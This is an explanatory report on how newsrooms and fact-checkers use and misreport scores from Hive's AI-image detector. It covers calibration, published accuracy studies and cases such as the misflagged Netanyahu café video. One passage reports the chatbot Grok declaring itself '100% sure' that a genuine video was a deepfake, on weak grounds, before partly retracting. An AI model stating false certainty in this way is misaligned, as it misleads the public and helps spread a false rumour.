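# How newsrooms and fact-checkers use Hive's AI-image detector on viral images

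## What is Hive's detector, and what does its score say?

Hive is a San Francisco company that sells AI models to other businesses, and one of its products estimates whether a picture, video, sound clip or text came from an AI generator. Journalists and fact-checkers run viral images through it during wars, disasters and elections, and often call it Hive Moderation or Hive Detect. The detector gives each item a percentage score that represents how likely it is to be AI-generated. In December 2024 Hive announced a two-year contract to supply deepfake detection to the US Department of Defense. By December 2026 Hive had renamed itself Deploy.

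Fact-checkers want a fast tool because there are many fakes and they spread within hours. Chopra (2026) reported in *What's real anymore?* that the news agency AFP had published more than 500 debunks about the Iran war by 1 April 2026, about a month into it. Between a fifth and a quarter of them involved AI, which is at least 100 cases, or three a day. Chopra also describes an AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa collapsing, which had 10 million views on X about 20 hours after it was posted and more than 12 million before a correcting note appeared under it. The share of AI fakes is similar in ordinary times. In *What's the harm?* (2026), the British charity Full Fact put AI-generated falsehoods at nearly a quarter of everything it checked as of October.

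So most of what these organisations debunk involves no AI. If someone posts a real photograph of an old warehouse fire and says it shows last night's air strike, the claim is false, but the detector should still give the photograph a low score.

### The free tools

The simplest way for a reporter to use the detector is to upload a file to the Hive Detect web page. Hive also offers a Chrome extension, which has about 50,000 users and needs no login. The user right-clicks an item on a web page, or pastes or uploads one, and a window shows the percentage and the generator that most likely made the item, such as Midjourney.

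In November 2025 Hive added a bot on X, described in its *Introducing New Free X Bot To Analyze and Detect AI-Generated Content* (2025). Anyone can tag Hive's account under a post and ask in ordinary words whether the picture is real. The bot replies in the thread with its scores and the most likely generators, and breaks videos and audio down frame by frame. The reply is public, so everyone reading the thread can see the score before any reporter has looked at the picture.

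Since January 2026, Hive has also sold a version for teams, including newsrooms, with shared histories and longer uploads. Hive presents it as the way to use results commercially.

### From pixels to a percentage

Hive's detector is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories after training on labeled examples. According to *Image and Video Detection*, Hive's customer documentation, it was trained on millions of AI-made and human-made images, the latter including photographs, art and memes from across the web. During training, a classifier computes a guess for each image, compares it with the label, and adjusts its internal weights slightly so that its next guess on a similar image is closer. After enough repetitions, the weights respond to whatever differences separate the two groups.

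An earlier version of Hive's detector, which the chip maker NVIDIA distributes, is a convolutional network called EfficientNet-B4, according to NVIDIA's *ai-generated-image-detection*. It slides small grids of weights across the picture and multiplies them with the pixel values underneath. Further layers then detect patterns in the results. A camera sensor leaves characteristic noise in a photograph, while a generator computes pixels differently and leaves other regularities, many of them too faint to see. Hive does not list the traces its detector picks up. For a comparable product, Google Cloud's *Detect AI-generated images* lists "pixel-level artifacts, noise patterns, and spectral anomalies". Spectral anomalies are oddities in how coarse and fine detail combine.

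The final layer of such a network typically produces two raw numbers, *a* for "AI-generated" and *b* for "not AI-generated", and a standard formula turns them into a score:

score = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The score depends only on the gap between *a* and *b*. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 2.2 gives 90%, and a gap of 6.2 gives 99.8%. Hive does not explicitly describe this step, but its two scores add up to 1, as they would under this formula. For example, the sample response in Hive's *AI-Generated and Deepfake Content Detection Playground* gives an image 0.02 for AI-generated and 0.98 for not AI-generated.

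The same response includes a separate deepfake score, which is 0.03 in the sample. Hive defines a deepfake as an image in which AI has mapped one person's face onto another's. A second model finds every face in the picture, scores each one and returns the highest score. "The Hive score" can therefore mean either number, and a real photograph with a swapped face may get a low AI-generation score and a high deepfake score.

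Hive's detector uses little besides an image's pixels. If the file carries C2PA metadata, a standard record of an image's origin, Hive reports that too, with a warning that metadata can go missing or be false. The score does not account for who took the image, when, where, or how it spread, and the classifier does not compare the image with a map, a weather record or an earlier copy.

### Errors, edits and watermarks

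A false positive is an authentic image or video that a detector calls AI-generated. For example, one tool, which Chopra does not name, gave a genuine clip of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, a score of 96.9%. A false negative is an AI-made or AI-altered image that a detector calls real, such as a generated picture of a flood that scores 3%.

An AI-edited image is a real photograph that someone has altered with an AI tool. The edit may be cosmetic, such as sharpening a blurred crowd, or it may change the picture's meaning, such as adding smoke above a government building. Hive's documentation doesn't make clear what score an edited photograph should get if, say, AI supplied a tenth of its pixels. It describes the model as deciding whether an input is "entirely AI-generated", which would exclude most edited photographs. But it also recommends the model for catching insurance evidence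 with "AI-generated augmentations", and the generators the model can identify include two inpainting tools, which redraw part of a picture.

A watermark check, by contrast, tests for a hidden signal that some generators deliberately put in their output. Google embeds one called SynthID in content from its own AI programs, according to the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters. When Indicator, a publication on digital deception, gave Google's Gemini chatbot ten lightly edited screenshots of Gemini-made images, the chatbot consistently identified them as coming from Google's AI. A check for a particular watermark can only identify images from generators that use it.

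### Why 99.8% is not an accuracy rate

Hive describes its detector's score as a "model-generated confidence value". A score of 99.8% for a picture of a bombed hospital would mean a 1-in-500 chance of error only if the detector were calibrated, meaning that 998 in every 1,000 similar images with scores near 99.8% were AI-made. To check this, someone would have to gather many such images and establish independently where each came from. Hive's documentation offers no calibration data.

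Even a known error rate doesn't settle how far to trust a positive result, because that also depends on what share of the images people submit are AI-made. Suppose a detector catches 96% of AI images and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. If half of 1,000 images are AI-made, it raises 480 correct flags and 10 false ones, so 98% of its flags are right. If only 50 of the 1,000 are AI-made, the same detector raises 48 correct flags and 19 false ones, so only 72% are right. The share of AI images probably differs considerably between a fact-checker's inbox and the X bot's mentions, and no one knows exactly what it is in either.

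Hive recommends treating an image as AI-generated if it scores 0.9 or above, and a video if any single frame does. It advises customers to adjust these thresholds to their own needs. The video rule calls for some caution because longer clips give the detector more chances to make an error. If a detector wrongly flagged one genuine frame in 1,000, and the errors were independent, a genuine clip of 300 frames would have a 26% chance of at least one false flag. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, so errors cluster.

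The documentation gives no error rate for the 0.9. It also omits how many news photographs the training set contained and how anyone verified that the "human-made" images were authentic, which matters for pictures gathered from the web. NVIDIA lists the earlier version's data collection and labelling methods as "Unknown".

### The accuracy claims and the study behind them

Hive's product page, *AI-Generated & Deepfake Content Detection*, claims "industry-leading accuracy" and tells publishers that they can use the detector to verify submitted images. Its main evidence is a 2024 independent study that called Hive "the clear winner". Hive's *Clear Winner* (2024) attributes the study to researchers at the University of Chicago. In that study, *Organic or Diffused*, Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) examined whether people and software can tell human art from AI images.

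The study used 280 works by 53 artists in seven styles, from anime to watercolour, and 350 images that five generators made from captions of some of those works. The researchers ran five automated detectors on the collection and showed the same kinds of image to human judges. They counted a detector score above 60% as AI and one below 40% as human, and left out the few in between. Hive's detector was right 98.03% of the time. It flagged none of the human art and missed 3.17% of the AI images. The next-best detector, Optic, wrongly flagged 24.47% of the human art, and 13 expert artists reached 83% accuracy. The "clear winner" quotation therefore represents the study fairly.

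It carries over to news photographs less well. Photography was one style of the seven, and Ha and colleagues say in a footnote that they treated photographs "as art, not as records of real events". That leaves at most 40 real photographs behind the finding of no false positives. Zero errors in 40 tries is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true error rate of about 7%. Even for all styles together the published rates fit 210 human works rather than 280, presumably because the other 70 went into a separate test of AI upscaling, and zero in 210 still allows about 1.4%. (The upscaled works, incidentally, got scores much like those of untouched human art, which is mildly reassuring about cosmetic edits.)

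The images were also cleaner than those a fact-checker is likely to get from a messaging app, because the artists sent their own files. When the researchers applied heavy JPEG compression to the AI images, the share that Hive's detector caught fell from 96.83% to 91.88%, and with added noise it fell to 88.73%. They did not run the compression test on human work, so the results don't show how often the detector would mistake a real photograph for an AI image after several rounds of reposting.

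The study used a lower threshold than the 0.9 (90%) that Hive recommends, counting an image with a score of 70% as AI, for example. A stricter threshold can add misses but not false positives, so the miss rate for someone who follows Hive's advice may be higher than the study's 3.17%.

The study's 98.03% figure comes from an older version of Hive's model and may not apply to the current one. Six of the eleven images that version missed came from Adobe Firefly, then the newest of the generators, and the researchers suspected that Hive had too few Firefly images to train on. Newsrooms face the same problem whenever a new generator comes out. Hive says its model has "vastly improved" since the study, and the researchers found that one trick for fooling it worked less well in June 2024 than in April. Hive's documentation now names more than 90 generators, up from nine at the time of the main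 test.

Hive has twice claimed more than the study shows. When it announced the X bot, Hive said the researchers had found its "image and video detection model" superior, but they tested only still images. Hive also claims that its detector beats human experts. That holds for unaltered images, but when the images were treated with Glaze, a tool artists use to disguise their style from AI models, the detector missed more of the AI-made ones than expert artists did (20.62% versus 8.97%).

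Pairing the detector with an expert raised accuracy on Glazed images from 87.12% to 92.54%, but lowered it on untouched images from 98.03% to 92.19%. Ha and colleagues concluded that people and software do best together, though their results support this only for the Glazed images. The experts saw only the picture, and the researchers excluded any answer from a participant who had seen the image before. A large part of a fact-checker's job, by contrast, is finding where an image appeared before.

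## How have fact-checkers used and reported its scores?

Fact-checkers rarely publish a score from Hive's detector on its own. They add a second detector, an expert's opinion, a watermark check, the original photograph, or sometimes only a remark about the account that posted the picture. The fact-checks below are selected examples, not a count of all uses, and more than half come from Lead Stories, a US fact-checking site. All are published articles, so they can't show how often a reporter dropped a story after getting a confusing score.

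### Scores with little beside them

On 28 October 2025, the day Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica, an X account posted a picture of floods and damage in the town of Black River. Hive's detector gave the picture an AI-generation score of 99.8%. In the Lead Stories article *Photo That Shows Damage And Floods From Hurricane Melissa In Black River*, Tereszcuk (2025) wrote that, according to a detector, the image "was likely made by an artificial intelligence tool". The headline omits "likely" and ends with "NOT Real -- AI Fakery".

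Tereszcuk supports that verdict with the score and cites no visible flaw, original photograph or expert. The picture may well be AI-made, but a hurricane had just hit the country, so real photographs of flooding were likely. If the detector had wrongly flagged one, nothing else in the article would have revealed the error.

Lead Stories later corrected the article for a reason unrelated to the detector. The first version said the X post appeared before the storm's landfall, and a fact-checker at Russia's Provereno.Media pointed out that it appeared afterward. The timing matters because a picture of storm damage that circulates before the storm arrives is almost certainly fake or old. Tereszcuk still writes that a Russian Telegram channel posted the image while Melissa was heading toward Jamaica. If that is right, the timing of the Telegram post is better evidence than the detector's score,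 but Tereszcuk draws no conclusion from it.

VERA Files' *AI-generated Taiwan flooding photos, MISLEADING* (2025) similarly relied on Hive's detector. In August 2025 the Philippine fact-checking organisation examined Facebook pictures of tilting buildings and collapsed roads, which a page called "EndTimes News" had presented as news from Taipei. It reported a "99.9% likelihood of AI-manipulation" from Hive and used no other tool. It also stated that Typhoon Danas had not tilted buildings, torn apart highways or brought down bridges. That would settle the question by itself, but VERA Files names no source for it. VERA Files also mentions that the page tends to post clickbait, which is only a reason for suspicion.

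VERA Files calls the Taiwan pictures "AI-generated" in its headline and "exaggerated using AI" in its verdict. The second phrase suggests that the pictures started as real photographs, but a score of 99.9% doesn't show whether they did.

### Does a second detector help?

In November 2025, after Typhoon Tino flooded the Philippine province of Cebu, a picture of flooded houses below a half-deforested mountain spread with a caption that began "Cebu is drowning" and blamed developers. VERA Files' *Circulating photo of ‘Cebu is drowning’ AI-GENERATED* (2025) reports that Hive's detector and another detector, WasItAI, both flagged the picture, but gives neither score. The verdict is "Fake", "based on the results from AI detection tools", but the text below it describes the picture as "likely generated".

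The picture also had a visible Google Gemini logo in its lower right corner. VERA Files mentions the logo only after the detectors. It is arguably the better evidence, because readers can see it for themselves and someone who wants people to believe a real photograph has no reason to add one.

Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Giant Sea Worm Emerging Behind Cruise Ship Is AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Hive's detector rated the video 99.9% likely to contain AI-generated content and that a competitor, Sightengine, rated it 78%. Lead Stories presents the two results as agreeing. A score of 78% from Hive's detector would fall below Hive's recommended threshold of 90%, but the two companies' scores may not be on the same scale.

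A second detector adds less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the earlier example, a detector catches 96% of AI images and wrongly flags 2% of real ones in a batch where 50 of 1,000 images are AI-made, so 72% of the images it flags are AI-made. If a second, equally good detector made its errors independently, 99% of the images that both flagged would be AI-made. If the second repeated half of the first one's false flags, the figure would be about 83%. If the two made exactly the same errors, it would stay at 72%.

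The two detectors probably make some of the same mistakes, because both analyze the image itself and were probably trained on output from many of the same generators. When a photograph has lost detail through reposting, both also analyze the same degraded copy. Neither VERA Files nor Lead Stories cites a figure for how often two detectors err together, so a reader can't tell where between 72% and 99% such a pair would fall.

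This hardly matters for the sea worm, because worms as big as cruise ships don't exist, and Lead Stories noted that this one resembles a sandworm from the 2021 film *Dune*. It matters for the Cebu picture because the flood was real, and the typhoon that caused it had killed 224 people by the official count. A score is most useful for plausible scenes like this one, where a false positive would also do the most damage.

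### Asking an expert

Check Your Fact, another US site, has reported the score alongside an expert's opinion. In June 2024 it examined a picture of a fire near a tent camp in Rafah, Gaza, taken from an Instagram video with more than 200,000 likes. An Israeli airstrike had recently led to a fire in Rafah that killed 45 Palestinians. Sellers reported a score of 99% and a verdict of "False" in *Image Purporting To Show Fire In Rafah Near Tent Camp Is AI-Generated*.

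Sellers also emailed the picture to Walter Scheirer, a media forensics researcher at the University of Notre Dame. Scheirer called it "likely the product of a generative AI algorithm" combined with an editing tool. He said that it looks cartoonish and that the scene doesn't resemble recent photographs of Rafah from authoritative news sources, both of which readers can check. The comparison with other photographs adds to Hive's result because the detector doesn't make one. Sellers doesn't say whether Scheirer knew the score before answering. If he did, his opinion is somewhat less independent.

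Scheirer also commented on a supposed portrait of Prince George and Princess Charlotte in March 2024, shortly after news agencies had retracted a manipulated photograph of their family. Sellers wrote in *Facebook Image Purporting To Show Portrait Of Prince George And Princess Charlotte* that Hive's detector "reveals" the image to be AI-generated, but did not give the percentage in the text. Scheirer pointed to the cartoon style and a malformed thumb, and Sellers to a hand with four fingers. These were good signs of AI generation in early 2024, but they become less useful as generators get better at hands.

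In both articles, Sellers also cites an earlier fact-check that called the picture AI-generated, from USA Today for the Rafah image and Full Fact for the portrait, but doesn't explain how either outlet reached its conclusion. If an earlier fact-check also relied on a detector, citing it adds less evidence than it seems to.

### Watermarks, originals and admissions

A watermark check corroborates the score better than a second classifier does. Lead Stories' *Image Claiming To Show Fertility Signs Is AI-Generated* (2026) examines a picture of two blobs of mucus labeled "feritle" and "non-feritle". Hive's detector gave it a score of 99.9%, and Google's SynthID tool found Google's AI watermark in it. Heavy compression might cause two classifiers to misclassify the same real photograph, but it is very unlikely to create Google's watermark. The check also covers more generators than it used to,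 since Lead Stories lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Kakao as partners that use SynthID.

Neither result shows whether the picture is medically accurate, because an AI-made diagram can be correct. Lead Stories used a Cleveland Clinic article on cervical mucus to check that.

On 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, an X account posted an AI-edited picture of the Canadian singer Tate McRae in a red "Make America Great Again" cap. In *Tate McRae Did NOT Post 'Make America Great Again' Photo* (2026), Lead Stories reported scores of 99.9% from Hive's detector and 99% from Sightengine, and a SynthID result of "made or edited with Google AI". Lead Stories also found the original, which McRae had posted on Instagram in January. In that photo, the red cap had a small Adidas logo.

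A real photograph with a new slogan on the cap scored as high as a wholly invented scene might. One possible reason is that many AI editors redraw the whole picture even when the user asks for a small change. Lead Stories wrote that three tools had concluded the image was edited, but none of their results distinguishes an edit from a fabrication. The January photograph shows that the image was an edit, and it would have disproved the claim without any detector.

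In one case from the Iran war, a fact-checker may have mistaken an AI-enhanced image of a real event for a wholly AI-generated one. Alphonso (2026), in *AI-Generated Images Falsely Linked To US-Israel-Iran Conflict*, examined a picture of a huge explosion in Erbil, Iraq, for the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM. Hive's detector gave it a score of 88.4% and Google's Gemini found a SynthID watermark, and Alphonso called it "fake and AI-generated". Six days later, AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) described an Erbil picture with the same watermark. AFP had found the original, which showed the same scene with a far smaller fire and less smoke. The two outlets probably examined the same picture, in which case BOOM was right that AI had been used but wrong to suggest that the whole scene was synthetic.

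Alphonso also examined a picture that supposedly showed the funeral of girls killed in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, with rows of shrouded bodies and framed portraits. BOOM reported the score first, at 100%, then pointed out two distorted faces and a portrait that appears twice. Malashenko (2026), writing for Lead Stories in *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral*, first described merged hands, blank portraits and a face lit from below with no light source. Malashenko then quoted the account that seems to have posted the picture first, which admitted sharing an "AI-generated photo symbolically". After that, the article gave the score, 99.9%, and said it "corroborated the visual analysis".

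The admission makes this verdict one of the most secure in the sample, and Malashenko's article would be nearly as strong without the score. Full Fact reached the same conclusion about the funeral picture based on the admission and an analysis by Siwei Lyu, a forensics expert at the University at Buffalo. Malashenko also makes clear that the strike happened and compares the picture with published photographs of the funeral. Without that context, a reader could easily take "AI image" to mean that no girls had died.

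### What outlets do with middling scores

The Erbil picture's score of 88.4% is below Hive's recommended threshold of 90%, but outlets have cited even lower scores in support of an AI verdict. In March 2026, Lead Stories examined a picture of rescue workers pulling the body of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, from rubble, and reported that Hive's detector gave it 64.1% (Schenk, 2026, *AI Photo Of Khamenei Body Pulled From Rubble By Rescue Workers*). Under the standard formula, that score corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 between the two raw numbers, compared with 6.9 for a score of 99.9%.

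Schenk sensibly based the headline and verdict on a SynthID watermark and put the score last. Schenk also checked the chatbot's work. Gemini had listed a six-fingered hand among the signs of AI, but Lead Stories counted five fingers. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, writing about what appears to be the same picture, listed Hive's detector among five tools that "flagged it as AI-generated", but didn't give a score. If Dawn's result was close to 64.1%, readers couldn't tell from "flagged" how weak it was.

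A US election picture from August 2024 of Donald Trump posing with Black women also got a middling score, which Check Your Fact's *Viral Image Of Trump Posing With Black Female Supporters Is AI-Generated* (2024) gives as "only 73.3%". Check Your Fact warned readers that added grain or texture can trick detectors, and it also relied on deformed fingers in the image and an earlier USA Today report. The warning is welcome, but it only explains why an AI image might score low and gives readers no reason to doubt a high score.

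Videos have drawn middling scores too. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows U.S. Warship On Fire After Iranian Attack* (2026) cites a score of 84.4%, along with smoke that moves too smoothly, parts of the ship that warp and flicker, and a news search that found no such attack. The search is strong evidence because an attack like this on a US warship would be widely reported. A similar search would be much weaker evidence against a video of a flooded street in a small town, which might get little news coverage even if it were real.

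Fact-checkers occasionally cite a low score as evidence that a picture is real. After the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024, an X user posted a photograph of him with six fingers on his raised fist and called it AI-generated. Check Your Fact's *No, Image Of Trump Taken At July 13 Assassination Attempt* (2024) found that someone had altered a photograph by Evan Vucci of the Associated Press, which showed five fingers. Hive's detector rated the original "not likely to contain AI-generated or deepfake content". Including the rating was reasonable, but the photograph's authenticity was already established, since Vucci had talked in a video about taking it and *Time* had put it on a cover.

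### Naming the generator

Outlets often report which generator the detector identifies as an image's likely source. Sellers wrote that Midjourney was "probably used" for the Rafah fire image, and Check Your Fact named Stable Diffusion for the Trump picture. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows A Ship Swamped By A Massive Wave* (2026) calls ByteDance's Seedance 2 the "probable source" in its opening and the weaker "potential source" further down.

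Hive bases both its score and its guess about which generator made an image on the same pixels. Whatever makes the score wrong could also make the guess wrong, so the guess is not a second piece of evidence. Naming a product still makes a verdict sound more forensic, and neither outlet tells readers how often such guesses are right. A classifier can also name only the generators it was trained to recognize, so it will give the output of a brand-new one the wrong name or none.

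The Khamenei picture is the only case here in which other evidence could be used to check Hive's guess about the generator. Hive's detector found its strongest signal for Gemini 3, with a score of only 64.1%, and the image's SynthID watermark independently linked it to Google. It is encouraging that Hive got the company right, but this is a single case. Nobody confirmed Hive's guess of Midjourney for the Rafah fire. Lead Stories says the ship video's creator remains unknown, so Seedance 2 is still a guess.

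The detector's guess about which generator made an image can be a useful lead. If the guess is a Google model, the obvious next step is to check for a SynthID watermark. If the guess is a generator released after the earliest known copy of the image appeared, it must be wrong.

When Lead Stories checked a viral video of a ship, Hive's detector gave the video an AI-generation score of 81.1%. Sightengine gave 99%, but Lead Stories had uploaded only a still thumbnail there, so the two tools analyzed different material. A reverse image search provided better evidence. It found an Instagram copy from March 2026, seven months older than the viral post, with an AI label and a caption that described the footage as AI-generated.

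### How the number reaches the reader

The most accurate wording gives the score as a likelihood, as in "99.8% likely AI generated" for the Melissa picture. Some outlets wrongly present it as the share of the content that AI made. Tereszcuk (2025), in *Video Of Tsunami Wave Destroying A City Is NOT Authentic*, wrote that a detector had found a TikTok clip to be "99.5 percent generated" by AI. An analysis by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, makes the same mistake. As reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2024), it says that Hive's detector rated pictures of Trump with Black supporters "99.9 percent AI generated".

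Verbs can also overstate what a detector does. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Video Shows Enormous Whale Breaching, Swamping Workers With A Wave*, wrote that the tool "determined with 99.9% confidence" that the clip was AI-generated. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Showing Downtown San Francisco Flooding Is AI-Generated* (2026) has it that Hive's detector "determined" the video was 99.6% likely to be AI-made. A classifier estimates, and "rated" or "estimated" would be more accurate. (The San Francisco video had also appeared on TikTok with an AI label, which Lead Stories rightly mentions first.)

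Most of the outlets print the score to one decimal place, but the decimal means very little to a reader without calibration data. BOOM's 100% for the Minab picture is worse because it leaves no room for error. The standard formula for such scores never quite reaches 100%, so either the display or the reporter probably rounded up.

Lead Stories and Check Your Fact usually add a screenshot of the result. Readers can use it to confirm that the reporter copied the number correctly, but not to repeat the test, since another copy of the file or a later version of the model may produce a different score.

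Fact-checkers often state a finding more firmly in the headline than in the text. The Melissa, Cebu and ship checks all use "likely" in the text but omit it from the headline. The labelled earlier copy justifies the stronger wording in the ship check, but the Melissa check has only the score to support it. Other headlines state only what the reporter established, such as that McRae "Did NOT Post" the photo or that the Khamenei picture "Has SynthID Watermark".

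None of the Melissa, Taiwan, Cebu, Rafah, sea-worm and fertility checks includes an error rate or Hive's 90% threshold. When the last two appeared in autumn 2026, Lead Stories could have cited at least one independent error rate. NewsGuard had tested five detectors that spring, including Hive's and Sightengine, and 13.33% of their results on authentic war photographs were wrong.

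## How reliable is it on news images, and what happens when it is wrong?

The University of Chicago study tested Hive's detector on art, but NewsGuard tested it on news images in late April and early May 2026 (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). NewsGuard took 15 authentic images related to the Iran war from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press, *The Guardian* and Google Earth, and used ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok to make two altered copies of each.

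For the light edit, they asked the AI tool to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary things in the background. For the heavy edit, they asked for a change to the picture's meaning, such as a missile hitting a ship, smoke over a nuclear facility or different flags. They cropped the Gemini edits to remove the watermark. They ran the resulting 45 images through the free or cheapest version of five detectors, and counted a score of 50% or more as a verdict that the image was AI.

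The table shows how many of the 15 images in each group the detectors called AI-generated. NewsGuard gives the results for light edits as percentages, which correspond to whole numbers of images.

| Detector | Authentic | Lightly edited | Heavily edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive's detector | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |

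Hive's result for the heavy edits is uncertain because NewsGuard gives two conflicting figures. It reports that the detector identified "nine" of the 15 as fake, a rate of 73.33%, but nine of 15 is 60%, and 73.33% would be eleven. Hive's detector ranks fourth of the five either way.

Hive's detector made no mistakes on the authentic photographs. NewsGuard reports an overall false-positive rate of 13.33%, or ten errors in 75 results, but all ten came from ScamAI, ZeroGPT and AI or Not, so it would be unfair to cite that rate as Hive's.

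Hive's detector is weakest on heavily edited images. It passed four or six of the 15 as real, although the edits had changed what each image meant. A newsroom that got a low score for a photograph of smoke above a real nuclear site would have little reason to conclude that the smoke was in the original. The detector does catch some edits of this kind, such as the edited picture of Tate McRae's cap, which scored 99.9%, but NewsGuard's results suggest that it misses many. Using the 90% threshold that Hive recommends would have caught no more of the 15.

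The detectors differ partly because their makers designed them to flag different things. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, told NewsGuard that its model will classify a real image as AI-manipulated if it detects an AI filter. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said its base model is meant to flag fully AI-generated or heavily edited images. Hive did not reply to NewsGuard, but its documentation describes a model for "entirely AI-generated" inputs, which would fit Hive's results. A detector that flags every trace of AI will catch more of the harmful edits, but its verdict won't help a reporter tell them from the harmless ones. ScamAI even flagged more of the light edits than the heavy ones.

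The detectors disagreed on 35 of the 45 images. They wrongly flagged authentic images only ten times, so they must have agreed on at least five of the 15 authentic images and at most five of the 30 edited ones. One edited photograph showed an Iranian missile with "No Kings", a reference to protests against Trump, written on it. Three detectors called it AI-generated and two called it real.

### How much can 15 photographs show?

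Zero errors in 15 is a good result, but the sample is too small to show that errors are rare. If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of authentic photographs, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets through 15 without a mistake is (1 − *p*)¹⁵. That chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

A detector that wrongly flags 18% of authentic war photographs would still have a 1-in-20 chance of flagging none of those in NewsGuard's audit. The true rate for Hive's detector may be far lower. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, NewsGuard would have needed to test about 300 authentic photographs and find no errors.

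The evidence that Hive makes fewer false flags is stronger in the comparison with ScamAI than in the one with ZeroGPT. ScamAI wrongly flagged six photographs that Hive did not. If the two detectors were equally prone to false flags, each of those errors would have been equally likely to be Hive's, and all six would be ScamAI's only one time in 64. The same calculation for ZeroGPT's three errors gives one in eight, so its worse record could easily be bad luck.

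Blachez and colleagues included no wholly AI-generated images, so their audit does not measure how often Hive's detector would miss invented scenes, such as the false picture of the Minab funeral, which it was mainly built to detect. Their authentic images came from established outlets and Google Earth, while a fact-checker is more likely to doubt a phone picture from an unknown account. ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, told NewsGuard that unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can all cause false positives, and that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features. He was talking about his own product, but there is no obvious reason why Hive's would not have the same problem.

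*The New York Times* ran a larger test in February 2026, with more than a dozen detectors and chatbots and over 1,000 scans. The tools did better on real images than on fakes. They were weak on AI-edited photographs, such as the altered picture of a woman under arrest in Minneapolis that the White House posted. NewsGuard later found the same pattern in Hive's detector. In the *Times*'s 2023 test, which the NZ Herald reprinted, adding a little grain to AI images caused Hive's detector to classify them as real photographs.

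### The Netanyahu café video

The best-documented false positive from Hive's detector on news material is a video of Benjamin Netanyahu that scored 96.9%. Rumours of his death began in the second week of the Iran war, and Tuquero (2026) traced them for the US fact-checking site PolitiFact in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*. On 9 March 2026, people claimed that Iranian missiles had killed Netanyahu's brother. Two days later, Netanyahu missed a meeting of the military cabinet, and a video, probably AI-made, showed a man who looked like him lying on rubble.

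A screenshot from Netanyahu's video press conference on 12 March seemed to show six fingers on one of his hands. Fact-checkers soon explained that the extra finger was the edge of his palm, but this made little difference. Between 9 and 17 March the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms.

On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from the Sataf café near Jerusalem in which he gets a coffee, jokes about the rumours and shows five fingers on each hand. The same day, an X account called Sprinter Press wrote that an AI-detection app had shown the video to be "96.9% created with AI" and "not real". IBTimes UK's *'They Say I'm What?'* (2026) reproduces the post, which doesn't name the app. NewsGuard identified the app as Hive's detector and published a screenshot of an X post that cited the result. Other tools gave the opposite result, according to Chopra.

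Like some fact-checkers, Sprinter Press misread the score as the share of the content that was AI-generated, rather than the likelihood that it contained AI-generated material. Other users claimed that the score proved Netanyahu was dead. Even if the video had been AI-made, it wouldn't have proved that, because a living politician's staff can also use AI.

People also asked Grok, the chatbot built into X. According to The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026), Grok answered that it was "100% sure" the clip was a deepfake. Its reasons included that a prime minister wouldn't chat about covert operations in a public café and that nobody had reported such a visit. Grok later partly backed down and said Netanyahu had been to a real café, but by then two pieces of software had supported the rumour.

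The best evidence that the video was real came from outside the file. The café posted its own photographs and footage of the visit on Instagram, and The Online Citizen cites a Reuters report that the café had also shared surveillance footage. Tuquero compared Netanyahu's video with one that a design studio had posted in September 2025, and found the same beams and shelves. The matching interior is fairly weak evidence by itself, because a forger could give an AI generator a photograph of the real café. The café's pictures are stronger evidence, because they came from someone other than Netanyahu's office and showed the same visit.

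Forensic analysis mostly supported this conclusion. GetReal Security, a deepfake-detection company co-founded by the Berkeley professor Hany Farid, found no sign of AI in the sound or the picture. Two researchers at Northwestern University, V.S. Subrahmanian and Marco Postiglione, got mixed results, but they established that a screen in the café showed a date in 2026, which sceptics had misread as 2024.

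BOOM sent the video to WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in verifying footage, and WITNESS passed it to three independent teams. As Chowdhury (2026) reports in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, none of the teams found significant evidence of AI manipulation. Some of their tools flagged odd pixels around the coffee cup, which the experts put down to the strong contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. Unlike the people who shared the 96.9% figure, the experts looked for the cause of their software's false alarms before they reached a verdict.

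None of this convinced the doubters. Netanyahu posted an outdoor video on 16 March, and users pointed to a ring that seemed to vanish from his finger. Community Notes on X, which users write to correct misleading posts, also labelled that video fake. On 17 March he appeared with the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee, and some people said his ears were the wrong shape.

### Why did the café video score 96.9%?

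Nobody outside Hive knows for certain what prompted the result, and Hive didn't answer NewsGuard's two emails about it. Blachez and colleagues think someone applied a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background, and that this "apparently" prompted the result. The experts who examined the video for BOOM suggest that the blurred background and smooth skin came from portrait mode, a common phone setting. If so, the video could have looked that way without any editing after filming.

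Both explanations are plausible, but both are inferences. NewsGuard's audit slightly supports the idea that blur was the cause, because its light edits included a blurred background and Hive's detector flagged four of the 15. But an AI image tool made those edits, and the detector may have responded to other traces the tool left. A simple, direct test would be to film the same person in the same café with portrait mode on and off and compare the scores. Neither NewsGuard nor BOOM reports having done this.

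NewsGuard also doesn't say whether the 96.9% score was for the whole clip or a single frame. Either way, it was above Hive's 90% threshold, so even a user who followed Hive's advice would have reached the same wrong verdict as Sprinter Press.

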